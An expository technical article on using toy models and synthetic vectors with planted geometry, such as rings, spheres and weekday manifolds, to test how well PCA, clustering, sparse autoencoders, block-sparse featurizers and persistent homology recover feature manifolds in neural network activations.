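# Toy models with planted geometry as tests of manifold discovery methods

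## Planted geometry and the methods it is used to test

Interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks represent and process information, and one branch of it looks for shapes in those representations. When a language model reads the name of a weekday, it computes a long list of numbers. If a researcher projects the lists for all seven days onto a well-chosen plane, the days form a ring in calendar order. Researchers have reported similar curves and surfaces for months, temperatures and colours, and *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) describes a sphere that holds the positions of stars and constellations. Researchers claim that several methods can find such shapes without labels. They test that claim with toy models with planted geometry, which are small networks or collections of artificial vectors in which the experimenter knows beforehand, or has good reason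 to expect, what shape is present.

Nobody knows the true geometry inside a large model, so a ring found by a search is hard to check. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found weekday rings in the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In Mistral, "very early on Monday" was shifted slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the ring represented continuous time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the weekdays and found that naming an hour of the day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as naming an hour did. When they pushed the activation halfway to the next day, the hour that the model predicted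 changed by less than 0.02 hours, whereas a push of the same size in a direction off the ring changed it by one to two hours. They concluded that the ring is better read as seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

It is just as hard to know what a search has missed. Engels and colleagues examined 1,000 clusters in GPT-2 and could not say why they had not found more interpretable shapes. They may have failed to interpret some of the candidates, most shapes may need more than two dimensions, the clustering may have been too weak, or there may be few shapes to find. Searching GPT-2 again with the same method would not settle which explanation is right.

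### Activations, directions and manifolds

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input or one token (a word or a piece of a word). In Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, each vector has 4,096 entries, so it is a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, and its dot product with an activation measures how far the activation extends along that direction.

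The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks store each concept as a direction, and that an activation is a weighted sum of the directions for whatever concepts are present:

x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction for concept i and zᵢ is its strength in the input. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, motivated the hypothesis with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, make the hypothesis exact by adding two conditions: at most K of the strengths are nonzero for any input, and an observer can work out the strengths from x alone. They prove that if the strengths also vary richly enough, no other equally economical dictionary of directions fits the same activations. So if the hypothesis is true of a network, there is a right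 answer for a method to recover.

M is usually much larger than the number of dimensions, d. A space of d dimensions has only d mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular, and superposition is the use of these extra directions to represent more concepts. This causes interference, because one concept's presence looks like a faint presence of every concept whose direction overlaps with it. Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five and arranged them as a pentagon. The features formed this ring because there were too few dimensions, not because they encoded a cyclic concept.

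Weekdays could be seven directions whose overlaps follow the order of the calendar, or a single object that requires its own plane. Text statistics alone can favour a ring arrangement. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that January appears with February and December more often than with August in Wikipedia text, and that a network can use such correlations by giving related months overlapping directions.

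The linear representation hypothesis can be extended by replacing each direction with a manifold, loosely a curved, low-dimensional set on which the activations for one concept lie. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) admit that the word is "partly convention" and "partly hope". They model an activation as a sum of a few points, one from each manifold that is present. If every manifold is a straight ray, the model reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Each manifold has an intrinsic dimension and also needs a space of some dimension to contain it. A circle has intrinsic dimension one, since one number gives the position on it, but it needs a two-dimensional plane. A helix also has intrinsic dimension one but needs three-dimensional space.

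Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature reducible, meaning it counts as more than one factor, if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and a text about one breed of dog might never activate the direction for another. A continuous ring is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate leaves only two possible values for the vertical one, and no rotation removes that dependence.

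### Three ways to plant a shape

The most direct way to plant geometry is to build the activations by hand, without a network. To plant a ring, the experimenter picks an angle θ, maps the pair (cos θ, sin θ) into a larger space with a random matrix that preserves lengths, and adds points from a few other shapes and some noise. Bhalla and colleagues did this in 128 dimensions with eight kinds of shape, from line segments and circles to tori and Möbius strips. The experimenter then knows which shapes went into each vector and where on each shape the point lay. However, the vectors follow the additive formula only because the experimenter built them that way. For this reason, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark with 16,384 planted directions a lower-bound test (discussed in Shi, Li and colleagues' 2026 survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*). Failure on such a test is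 stronger evidence against a method than success is for it, because the method's assumptions hold by construction.

Researchers can instead train a small network from scratch on a task whose symmetry suggests a shape. The usual choice is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where the network receives a and b and must output the remainder of a + b after division by m. With m = 7 this is weekday arithmetic, in which five days after Wednesday is Monday. Adding seven changes nothing, so a natural representation places the number a at the angle 2πa/7 and adds by rotating. Earlier studies by Liu and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues, which Engels and colleagues review, found circular representations in networks that had learned such tasks. Researchers still dispute what geometry the networks use to compute.

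The remaining way is to train the network on data whose best possible prediction has a known geometry. In a hidden Markov model, a hidden state moves at random between a few values and emits symbols. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. With three states, the three probabilities add up to one, so they define a point in a triangle, and the observer updates that point by Bayes' rule after each new symbol. Before training anything, the experimenter can compute every point the observer might reach. Shai and colleagues predicted a fractal pattern of such points and then found it in a transformer (the type of network behind language models) trained on the symbols.

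Trained networks are less reliable test cases than hand-built vectors because the task determines the correct answer but not necessarily the representation. A network can learn addition modulo 7 by memorising all 49 sums, with the seven numbers stored along perpendicular directions, equally far apart, so that they form no ring. A network that does use rotation may still place the number a at the angle 2πka/7 for some whole number k. With k = 2, the order around the ring is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so neighbours on the ring are not adjacent days of the week. Similarly, the symbols from a hidden Markov model determine an ideal observer's beliefs, but a network trained on them may not compute those beliefs accurately, or may store them in a nonlinear form that no linear projection reveals.

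When a method finds no ring in a trained toy network, either the method failed or the ring is absent. Karvonen and colleagues faced this problem in models trained on chess transcripts. According to Shi and colleagues, sparse autoencoders did worst there on strategy concepts that probes, which are simple predictors fitted with labels, also predicted poorly. A probe is a useful second check on whether the network represents the property at all, but the check is imperfect because even networks with random weights make many properties of their input readable, and a trained network may carry information that it never uses.

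### What goes into each method and what comes out

Principal component analysis (PCA) takes a cloud of activations and returns perpendicular directions, ranked by how much the cloud varies along them, with each point's coordinate on each direction. The directions are the eigenvectors of the cloud's covariance matrix. The ranking does not take into account what the directions mean. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences that named both an hour and a weekday, the first component varied with the hour, and the weekday ring lay in the second and third. PCA also finds only flat structure, so it can find the plane that contains a circle, but the researcher has to identify the circle by looking at the plot.

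Multidimensional scaling takes a table of the distances between every pair of points and produces a map, usually in two or three dimensions, whose distances match the table as closely as possible. With straight-line distances, the classical version gives the same picture as PCA. If one instead measures distance along paths through near neighbours, the map can unroll a curved sheet that PCA would squash. The method produces a map even when the fit is poor. For example, seven points at equal distances from one another need six dimensions, so any flat map of them distorts the distances.

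Clustering methods sort points into groups. The k-means algorithm needs the number of groups, k, and alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its points. On weekday activations with k = 7 it may well return the seven days, but on a continuous ring it returns arcs whose borders don't match any change in the data. Spectral clustering links similar points into a graph, then groups them using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from that graph, so it can keep a long curved strand in one group. K-subspace clustering replaces each centre with a flat subspace and alternates between assigning points to the nearest subspace and refitting the subspaces. It suits data in which each point belongs to one manifold much better than data in which points are sums from several manifolds. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) takes a related approach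 to language models, treating activation space as a collection of local regions that each have their own few directions of variation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions by rebuilding activations from a few of them at a time. In the notation of Bhalla and colleagues, training minimises

‖x − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(xW)

averaged over many activations x. The rows of D are the learned directions, each of length one. The vector z holds their strengths, which W computes from x, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the use of many directions at once, with λ setting the balance; the TopK variant drops the penalty and simply keeps the k largest strengths. Out come the dictionary and, for every activation, the short list of atoms that fired. A single atom covers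 only one direction, so a manifold has to involve several, whether a small group captures the whole of it or different atoms tile different parts. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same work from the company where it was done, gives the example of temperature in Llama-3.1-8B, where an atom for cold weather fires at one end of the curve and an atom for extreme heat at the other. To see the curve, a researcher has to group the atoms afterwards, for instance by clustering them.

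Block-sparse featurizers build the grouping into the dictionary, where each unit is a small set of directions that switch on or off together. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which develops one such design, stresses that the architecture of any dictionary method reflects an assumption about the geometry it will be used on. A test on planted shapes therefore also tests how well that assumption fits the shapes.

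Persistent homology takes a cloud of points and returns a list of its holes, with the range of scales over which each one lasts. The algorithm joins every pair of points closer than a distance r, fills in each triangle whose three sides are present (and the same in higher dimensions), and lets r grow. The holes that last over a wide range of r give estimates of the Betti numbers, which count connected pieces, loops and enclosed voids. These numbers are 1, 0, 0 for a disc; 1, 1, 0 for a circle; and 1, 2, 1 for a torus. For seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1, a loop appears at r = 0.87 and fills in at r = 1.95. The method returns this same long-lived loop whether the points are a thin sample of a continuous ring or seven isolated states.

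### Four targets and how to score them

A claim to have "found the weekday manifold" can mean at least four things.

| Target | Question for weekdays | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Which inputs involve a weekday at all? | F1, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected |
| Subspace | Which plane holds the ring? | Angle between the true and the recovered plane |
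| Position | Which day is it? | R² between true and predicted coordinates |
| Topology | Is it a ring, a disc or separate clumps? | Betti numbers |

A method can recover one target without recovering the others. Peng and colleagues define recovery of a direction and recovery of its activity separately, since an atom can point the right way and still fire on the wrong inputs. Block-sparse methods separate activity from position by design. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) describes the choice of group as showing which concept is present, and the coefficients inside the group as giving the position on that concept's manifold. PCA gives a plane and coordinates but does not identify when a feature is active. Persistent homology gives the manifold's topology but not the position of a particular value, such as Tuesday, on it.

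The most common score is R², the coefficient of determination. For a planted quantity f and a method's estimate f̂ of it,

R² = 1 − E[(f − f̂)²] / Var(f)

where E is the average over inputs. A score of 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the mean. For a ring one predicts cos θ and sin θ in place of θ, because an angle jumps from 360 degrees back to 0.

The score depends on the readout. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension, with activation f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The best linear readout of either feature has an R² of 1/2, however rare the features are. A readout with a ReLU has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is about 0.95 at p = 0.05. The ring with k = 2 is a perfect circle and identifies every day, yet a linear readout of the calendar angle from it scores exactly 0, because the ring's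 sines and cosines are uncorrelated with those of the calendar angle over seven evenly spaced days.

Many papers report R² for the whole activation, which they call variance explained, but this score can be high even when the recovered parts are wrong. In an experiment the survey describes, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and trained SAEs with 3,200 atoms. Two common variants explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the 3,200 directions had an atom pointing close to them. Without the planted directions, the 67% would have been the only measure available for those variants. TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions in the same setting, so the failure came from particular designs rather than from SAEs in general.

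PCA, multidimensional scaling, clustering, SAEs and persistent homology are blind in the sense that their calculations use no labels. Probes do use labels. For example, the circular probe of Engels and colleagues fits a linear map from the five largest principal components of the activations for day number α to the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7). It is sensitive to that ring but cannot find a shape that the researcher has not specified in advance.

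In practice, labels also get into blind methods through the researcher's choices. Bhalla and colleagues made their PCA plots from template sentences in which little varied except the weekday or the temperature, so the choice of template had already determined what variation PCA would pick up. Picking the second and third components because the ring shows up there also relies on knowing the answer. With a planted shape, the experimenter can run the whole search on mixed data, use the labels only for scoring, and count both the shapes the method found and those it missed.

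## Theory of when a dictionary can recover a manifold

A score on a planted shape means little until one has settled how the shape enters an activation and what counts as recovering it. Bhalla and colleagues define both. Their model, the additive mixture of manifolds, writes an activation as

x = Σ fᵢ(mᵢ), summed over the manifolds i in S, with each mᵢ a point on manifold Mᵢ

Here S is the short list of manifolds that are present, and fᵢ places a position on manifold i in activation space. A sentence about a cold Monday might contribute one point from the temperature curve and one from the weekday ring. Each manifold lies in a flat subspace of kᵢ dimensions, which may be shifted away from the origin. The linear representation hypothesis is the case in which every Mᵢ is a ray. Superposition begins when the kᵢ add up to more than d. For example, a 128-dimensional space has room for 64 rings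 in perpendicular planes, and a 65th has to overlap with the others. Bhalla and colleagues assume this model for their analysis but do not claim that real networks satisfy it.

A dictionary of landmarks cannot recover individual manifolds when each activation is a sum of points from several of them. The atoms of such a dictionary are typical points, and each activation is rebuilt as a weighted average of a few atoms. Suppose every activation is the sum of a point on one unit ring and a point on another in a perpendicular plane. A landmark near the data then contains a part from both rings. Bhalla and colleagues prove that if the landmarks approximate the data to within ε, each landmark is at least 1 − ε away from either ring alone. Covering every combination of 24 positions on each ring would also take 576 landmarks. A dictionary of directions can represent each ring separately, because one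 can keep the atoms for one ring and drop the rest.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let k be the number of dimensions that a manifold needs. An SAE captures the manifold at precision ε if some fixed set S* of at most k atoms satisfies

‖x − Σ zᵢ(x)Dᵢ‖ ≤ ε, summed over the atoms i in S*

for every point x on the manifold. The same few atoms must do the work everywhere, and their strengths then serve as coordinates.

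In tiling, by contrast, each atom responds to one region. Bhalla and colleagues compare this with place cells in the hippocampus, which each fire when an animal is in one part of its surroundings. Shattering is tiling in which different regions activate nearly disjoint sets of atoms. One atom, or very few, fires at each point, and the total number of atoms grows with the size of the manifold instead of with k. In dilution, several redundant atoms fire at each point, and the active set changes gradually along the manifold. The total number of atoms is often ten times k, and no compact group accounts for the whole shape.

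All of these codes can rebuild activations accurately, so reconstruction error does not distinguish them. Bhalla and colleagues regard dilution as the worst case for interpretation because the atoms follow no simple organising principle. They place the SAEs they trained on Llama-3.1-8B in this category.

### The subspace-recovery theorem

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an idealised sparse coder captures a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace, with a precision proportional to λ, under these conditions:

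- The dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly that subspace.
- The incoherence condition holds: μ, the largest absolute dot product between any two atoms in the dictionary, is below 1/(2k − 1).
- The reconstruction error on the manifold is at most λ.

For a ring, k = 2 and μ must be below 1/3, so the lines along any two atoms must be more than 70.5 degrees apart. For a sphere or a helix, μ must be below 1/5, so the lines must be more than 78.5 degrees apart.

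The proof first writes a point on the manifold as an exact combination of the k correct atoms. The sparse code reconstructs nearly the same point, so the difference between the two sets of strengths reconstructs to nearly zero. If the atoms overlap little, a good sparse coder can therefore put only a small weight, proportional to λ, on atoms outside the correct group, and dropping that weight barely changes the reconstruction. The bound contains the factor 1/(1 − (2k − 1)μ), which for a ring is already 10 at μ = 0.3.

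The idealised coder is orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds one atom at a time, choosing the best match to what remains unexplained. A trained SAE computes all its strengths at once, with one matrix multiplication and a ReLU. A large dictionary can rebuild the same point in many ways, and the theorem does not guarantee that this simpler encoder will choose the k correct atoms. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* calls this obstacle a representability gap. Its size depends on how well a linear function followed by a ReLU can approximate the ideal rule for switching an atom on.

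The theorem also assumes that training has put the right atoms in the dictionary. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* shows that this assumption can fail even when every factor is a ray and data are unlimited, because the training objective can favour atoms that merge two factors or split one. The bound on μ also covers only activations that are a point from one manifold. For an activation that sums points from four rings, the correct group has eight atoms, and the same classical guarantee requires μ below 1/15.

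### A ring coded by non-negative atoms

Two atoms along the axes of a plane can capture a ring of radius 1 centred at (2, 2) in that plane, meaning that the same two atoms fire at every point on the ring and rebuild each point exactly. The point at angle θ needs strengths 2 + cos θ and 2 + sin θ, which are both positive for every θ.

If the ring's centre is at the origin, the required strengths are cos θ and sin θ. Each is negative on half of the ring, where the ReLU sets it to zero. Two atoms with non-negative strengths reach only the wedge between them, so an SAE needs at least three atoms to cover the ring. Among any three directions in a plane, some pair has an absolute dot product of at least 1/2, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 1/3. This difficulty does not arise in the theorem because matching pursuit allows negative strengths.

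Four atoms at the compass points solve the problem. In the north-east quadrant, the north and east atoms fire with strengths sin θ and cos θ, and the other quadrants work the same way. The four atoms form a small fixed group, but opposite atoms never fire together, so this solution does not meet the definition of capture given above.

The alternative is to place many narrow atoms evenly around the ring. With n atoms, an ideal encoder can rebuild every point exactly from its two nearest atoms. The sum of their strengths, which the common L1 penalty measures, then averages tan(π/n)/(π/n). If TopK allows only one atom to fire, the average squared error is ½[1 − sin(2π/n)/(2π/n)].

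| Atoms on the ring | Average sum of strengths, two atoms firing | Average squared error, one atom firing |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 1.006 | 0.006 |

Both losses fall as the atoms get narrower, so an SAE can lower its training loss by tiling a ring with more than the four atoms needed to reconstruct it exactly. The first added atoms give most of the reduction, because the gap between each loss and its limiting value shrinks roughly as 1/n², where n is the number of atoms. A ReLU encoder can produce the four-atom code exactly, since each strength is the positive part of a cosine. It cannot produce the exact two-neighbour strengths for eight atoms, so a trained SAE that uses these narrower atoms will have some reconstruction error.

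Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on this kind of centred ring. They show solutions with 4, 8 and 24 atoms, where each atom fires on a narrower arc as the number of atoms grows. Each added atom reduced the total loss only slightly, but the loss could keep falling until there were dozens of atoms on the ring.

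### When common manifolds use up the dictionary

A small saving on one ring matters because all factors share a limited number of atoms. Michaud and colleagues describe this with a capacity-allocation model adapted from Ari Brill's work on neural scaling. Factor i is present in a fraction pᵢ of activations, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that factor when the SAE gives it nᵢ atoms. They assume that each atom serves a single factor and that the factors lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ), and training amounts to dividing N atoms among the factors. They acknowledge that real features overlap and so violate these assumptions.

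If every factor is a single direction that is simply on or off, one atom does all that is possible for it. The best SAE then covers the N most frequent factors, and each further atom finds a new one. On a manifold, additional atoms may keep reducing the loss. Michaud and colleagues let the loss on every factor fall as n^(−β) and the frequencies fall with rank as i^(−(1+α)). In the best allocation, moving an atom from one factor to another brings no gain, which gives

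nᵢ ∝ i^(−γ), with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

When α is smaller than β, γ is below 1 and rare factors keep receiving atoms, so the number of factors found grows in proportion to N. When β is smaller than α, most atoms accumulate on the most common manifolds, and the number of factors found grows only as N^(1/γ). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, a tenfold increase in atoms increases the number of factors found only about fivefold. A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case in which the most frequent factor was a manifold and all others were single directions. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million atoms found 3 million factors, and nearly all the other atoms went to that manifold.

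Whether real SAEs behave this way depends on α and β, and Michaud and colleagues could not determine either. To estimate α, they looked at how firing frequency falls with rank in SAEs from Gemma Scope, an open collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 language models. They measured slopes between −0.57 and −0.74 and suggested an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their formula the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative, outside the model's range. They also mentioned a highly speculative estimate from the scaling laws of language models, which gives an α of 0.07 or 0.34.

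To estimate β, they trained SAEs on single synthetic manifolds. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 atoms, with β around 0.05. That is below each of their suggested values of α, so a network full of such spheres would be in the harmful regime. But when they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, the loss levelled off at about two atoms per dimension, probably one for each direction along each axis, as in the compass code. They consider varying distances more realistic because features differ in intensity between inputs, and they call this probably the strongest argument against the danger.

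The encoder may explain the change. A narrow atom needs a threshold to stop it firing outside its arc, and a threshold that works at one radius fails at another. An atom that fires within 45 degrees of its direction at radius 1 would fire within 69 degrees at radius 2 and never at radius 0.5. Michaud and colleagues used ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, which apply thresholds. A TopK encoder ranks the atoms instead, and for a single ring the ranking does not depend on the radius, so their reassuring result may not extend to TopK SAEs.

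Crowding should also produce near-parallel atoms in the dictionary, because many atoms on one low-dimensional manifold must point in nearly the same directions. Michaud and colleagues did not find a large share of such atoms in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 atoms with a cosine above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, and in the one they inspected, those neighbours never fired in over 250 million tokens. Even one such pair breaks the incoherence condition of the recovery theorem. In the image classifier Inception-v1, a meaningful fraction of 7,680 atoms had a near-parallel neighbour, though these may be duplicates. Looking for near-parallel atoms can also miss moderate tiling, since 20 atoms spaced evenly around a ring are 18 degrees apart, and adjacent atoms have a cosine of only 0.95.

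### Regrouping scattered atoms

If an SAE has tiled a manifold, a researcher still has to find out which atoms belong together. Similar directions are a poor guide, because the two atoms that capture a ring may be perpendicular and atoms on opposite sides of a tiled ring point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead use the pattern of firing. They reduce each strength to sᵢ = +1 if the atom fires and −1 if it does not, and fit a pairwise Ising model, which comes from the physics of magnets:

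p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

The first sum runs over pairs of atoms and the second over single atoms. The field hᵢ accounts for how often atom i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures how strongly atoms i and j tend to fire together or apart, given the states of all the other atoms. It is zero exactly when the two are independent given those states. Atoms for goalkeepers and referees, for example, may be correlated only because both words occur in reports about football. If a third atom tracks football, the coupling between the first two can be close to zero despite the correlation.

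Computing the exact probabilities would require summing over every possible firing pattern. Bhalla and colleagues therefore fit the couplings by pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the other atoms predict each atom's state, and add a penalty that removes weak couplings. They then run Louvain community detection, which finds densely connected groups in a graph, on the absolute values of J. They apply PCA to the strengths within each group and keep the group if a few components explain much more of the variance than the rest.

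The signs of the couplings indicate how the SAE represents a manifold. Suppose a ring is present in 10% of activations. If two atoms capture it, they fire together in all of those activations. Independent atoms with the same firing rates would coincide in only 1% of activations, so the coupling between the two atoms is positive. If eight atoms shatter the ring into equal arcs, each fires in 1.25% of activations and no two ever fire together, so their couplings are negative. Exclusion takes far more data to detect than joint firing, because even independent atoms that fire this rarely would coincide only once in 6,400 activations on average.

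In dilution, the coupling J is positive between atoms for the same region and negative between atoms for distant regions. Bhalla and colleagues summarise a group by its signed cohesion, the average sign of J over all its pairs. A value near +1 in a group of about k atoms indicates capture. In a much larger group, a value near −1 indicates shattering and an intermediate value indicates dilution. Mixed couplings do not produce well-defined communities, so the additional PCA step is necessary. Bhalla and colleagues call such regrouping a workaround.

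The signs of the couplings can also mislead. In the compass code, the four neighbouring pairs have positive couplings and the two opposite pairs have negative ones. The signed cohesion is then 1/3, which suggests dilution even though four atoms cover the ring exactly. Seven atoms for seven separate weekdays would exclude one another as the tiles of a continuous ring do, so the couplings alone cannot settle the dispute about weekdays that Gupta and colleagues raised. If two manifolds nearly always occur together, their atoms will have positive couplings and may end up in one group.

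### Block sparsity as the matched prior

Block-sparse featurizers are an attempt to make regrouping unnecessary. *Structuring Sparsity*, by Fel and colleagues, derives them from the additive mixture plus one further assumption, that each factor fills only a low-dimensional linear subspace. If b perpendicular directions Dg span the subspace of factor g, an activation becomes

x = Σ zgDg + ε, summed over the factors g that are present

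where zg holds the b coordinates of the point within its subspace and ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each dimension.

Fel and colleagues then state what to expect before seeing x. Each factor is absent with probability 1 − π. If it is present, its coordinates are equally likely to lie anywhere in a ball of radius R. For a fixed dictionary, the most probable code is the one that minimises

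½‖x − zD‖² + λ × (number of active blocks), with λ = σ² log[((1 − π)/π) · vol(ball)]

The formula follows from taking the negative logarithm of the probability of z given x. The Gaussian noise contributes the squared error divided by 2σ². An absent block contributes −log(1 − π), and a present one contributes −log π + log vol(ball), regardless of its coordinates. Switching a block on therefore adds a fixed amount, which becomes λ when the whole expression is multiplied by σ². For a ring present in one activation in 32, with R = 1, λ is about 4.6σ², so a block is worth using only if it reduces the squared error by more than 9.2σ².

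An SAE that limits the number of atoms counts each coordinate separately, so capturing four rings would use eight atoms, whereas the block penalty would count four blocks. When the limit is low, an ordinary SAE does better by tiling, which means covering each region of a ring with a single direction (right-hand column of the table above). Fel and colleagues therefore interpret tiling as the predictable result of using the wrong prior.

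The word "matched" needs qualification. The exact value of λ depends on the units used for the coordinates, because the derivation compares a probability with a density. The prior also treats every position in the ball alike, so it favours the correct plane but does not favour a ring over a disc within it. Finally, the derivation holds the dictionary fixed, so it does not show that training will find the right subspaces.

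Finding the best set of blocks exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Fel and colleagues propose three approximations:

- The vanilla version computes the code with a freely learned linear encoder, then keeps a fixed number of blocks with the largest norms ‖zg‖.
- The Grassmannian version selects blocks in the same way, but keeps the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the transposed dictionary as its encoder, up to one learned scale.
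- The group lasso version multiplies each block by max(1 − θ/‖zg‖, 0), which removes blocks whose norm is below the threshold θ, and adds a penalty on the sum of the norms.

None of them uses a ReLU, so coordinates can be negative and a block with two directions reaches its whole plane. A ring centred on the origin therefore fits in one block. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) examines a Grassmannian version without the scale, in which the block directions are the only learned parameters. Because selection depends only on a block's norm, rotating the directions within a block leaves the result unchanged. The individual coordinates therefore have no fixed meaning, and Fel and colleagues run PCA on each block's contributions before interpreting them.

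All these designs fix the block size b before training, although a ring needs two dimensions and a helix three. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a penalty on the singular values of each block's encoder and decoder combined, which lets a block shrink to the dimension of its feature. It also proves that one sufficiently wide block can represent a feature and that every minimiser of the expected loss recovers the feature's subspace. However, gradient descent may not reach such a minimiser.

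Assuming a small linear subspace is stronger than assuming few intrinsic dimensions. A closed curve with coordinates cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ and sin 3θ has one intrinsic dimension but needs six directions, so a block of two cannot hold it. Fel and colleagues expect trained networks to avoid spreading factors over so many directions, because the subspaces of factors that are present together can stay separate only if their dimensions sum to at most d. Michaud and colleagues say they do not know how curves that ripple through many dimensions would affect the number of atoms an SAE uses.

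## Tests on synthetic vectors with known manifolds

The recovery theorem assumes that training has already put the right atoms in the dictionary. Synthetic vectors are the simplest way to check this assumption. The shapes are known to be present, so if a method misses one, the cause is the method, its settings or its training.

### One ring at a time

Engels and colleagues began with points spread evenly around a single ring in two dimensions. Their SAE had a ReLU encoder, a sparsity penalty and a learned offset, a constant vector that the decoder adds to every reconstruction. With two atoms, both fired on every point, and the offset centred the reconstructed ring on the origin. With ten atoms, the offset stayed near zero, the atoms spread around the ring, and only some of them fired on each point. Any rotation of the ten atoms would have worked about as well, so they concluded that a ring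 has no natural choice of directions.

The two-atom solution depends on the ring being present in every input. If only one input in ten contained the ring, the decoder would still add the offset to the other nine, and the atoms would have to fire just to cancel it.

The next dataset had two rings in perpendicular planes of a ten-dimensional space, and each point was equally likely to come from either ring. Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with 64 atoms and found that every atom still in use lay almost exactly in one of the two planes. They then used spectral clustering to split the atoms into two groups based on the angles between them, and each group matched one plane. When they rebuilt the data from one group at a time, leaving out inputs on which none of that group's atoms fired, they recovered the original rings almost exactly.

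This was an easy case because no vector contained both rings, the planes had no direction in common, and the researchers told the algorithm how many groups to find. It also helped that the SAE had tiled the rings, because neighbouring atoms on a tiled ring point in similar directions. If the SAE had instead used two perpendicular atoms for each ring, the angles between atoms would not have shown which ones belonged together.

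Engels and colleagues also needed a rule for deciding whether a recovered cloud of points is a single factor, so they turned their definition of reducibility into two measurements. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the cloud's two coordinates over all rotations. Mutual information measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, so a value near zero means that the cloud splits into independent parts. The mixture index is the largest share of points f that fit into a thin band,

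|v·f + c| < ε × (root mean square of v·f + c)

over all directions v and shifts c. A large share suggests that one part of the supposed factor is often absent. On one artificial distribution, the band held 64% of the points, and Engels and colleagues classed it as a probable mixture. On another it held 18%, and the coordinates remained strongly dependent at every rotation, so they classed it as irreducible.

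These measurements do not distinguish a continuous ring from separate states arranged in a circle. With ε = 0.1, the value used for weekdays, the mixture index is 22% for a perfect ring and 29% for seven evenly spaced points. In both cases the coordinates depend strongly on each other.

### Sums of four manifolds

Bhalla and colleagues tested SAEs on vectors that contain several manifolds at once. They made six variants of each of their eight shapes and placed the resulting 48 manifolds at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each vector was the sum of one random point from each of four manifolds, chosen with equal probability, plus negligible noise. They generated two million vectors for training and another million for evaluation.

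They centred every manifold on the origin and rescaled it to the same average size. Otherwise the Swiss rolls, which are rolled-up sheets with coordinates as large as 14, would have taken up most of the dictionary. But rescaling removes most of the variety among the simpler shapes. Six circles with different radii become six identical circles in different planes, and the same happens to the spheres, discs and line segments.

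The benchmark is also less crowded than its description suggests. The eight shapes need 21 dimensions in total, so the 48 manifolds, six of each shape, need 126, and the space has 128. The manifolds are therefore not in superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it, although their subspaces overlap slightly because they are randomly oriented.

Bhalla and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 512 atoms at nine values of k between 3 and 25, where k is the number of atoms that may fire on each input. They measured capture with a restricted R², which they computed for each manifold as follows:

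1. Select the vectors that contain the manifold.
2. Choose n atoms one at a time, each time taking the direction that explains most of what remains of the manifold's true contribution.
3. Set the strengths of all other atoms to zero and decode.
4. Compute R² between the result and the true contribution.

A score near 1 indicates capture when n equals the manifold's embedding dimension (two for a circle and three for a sphere). Because step 2 uses the true contributions, the score measures whether a good group of atoms exists, not whether a researcher without labels could find it.

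The restricted R² peaked near k = 4. At lower k, manifolds shared atoms, while at higher k, many redundant atoms fired at each point, which is the dilution described earlier. Bhalla and colleagues also tracked this change by measuring how many atoms fire on at least a tenth of a manifold's points and how widely the points that activate each atom are spread over the manifold.

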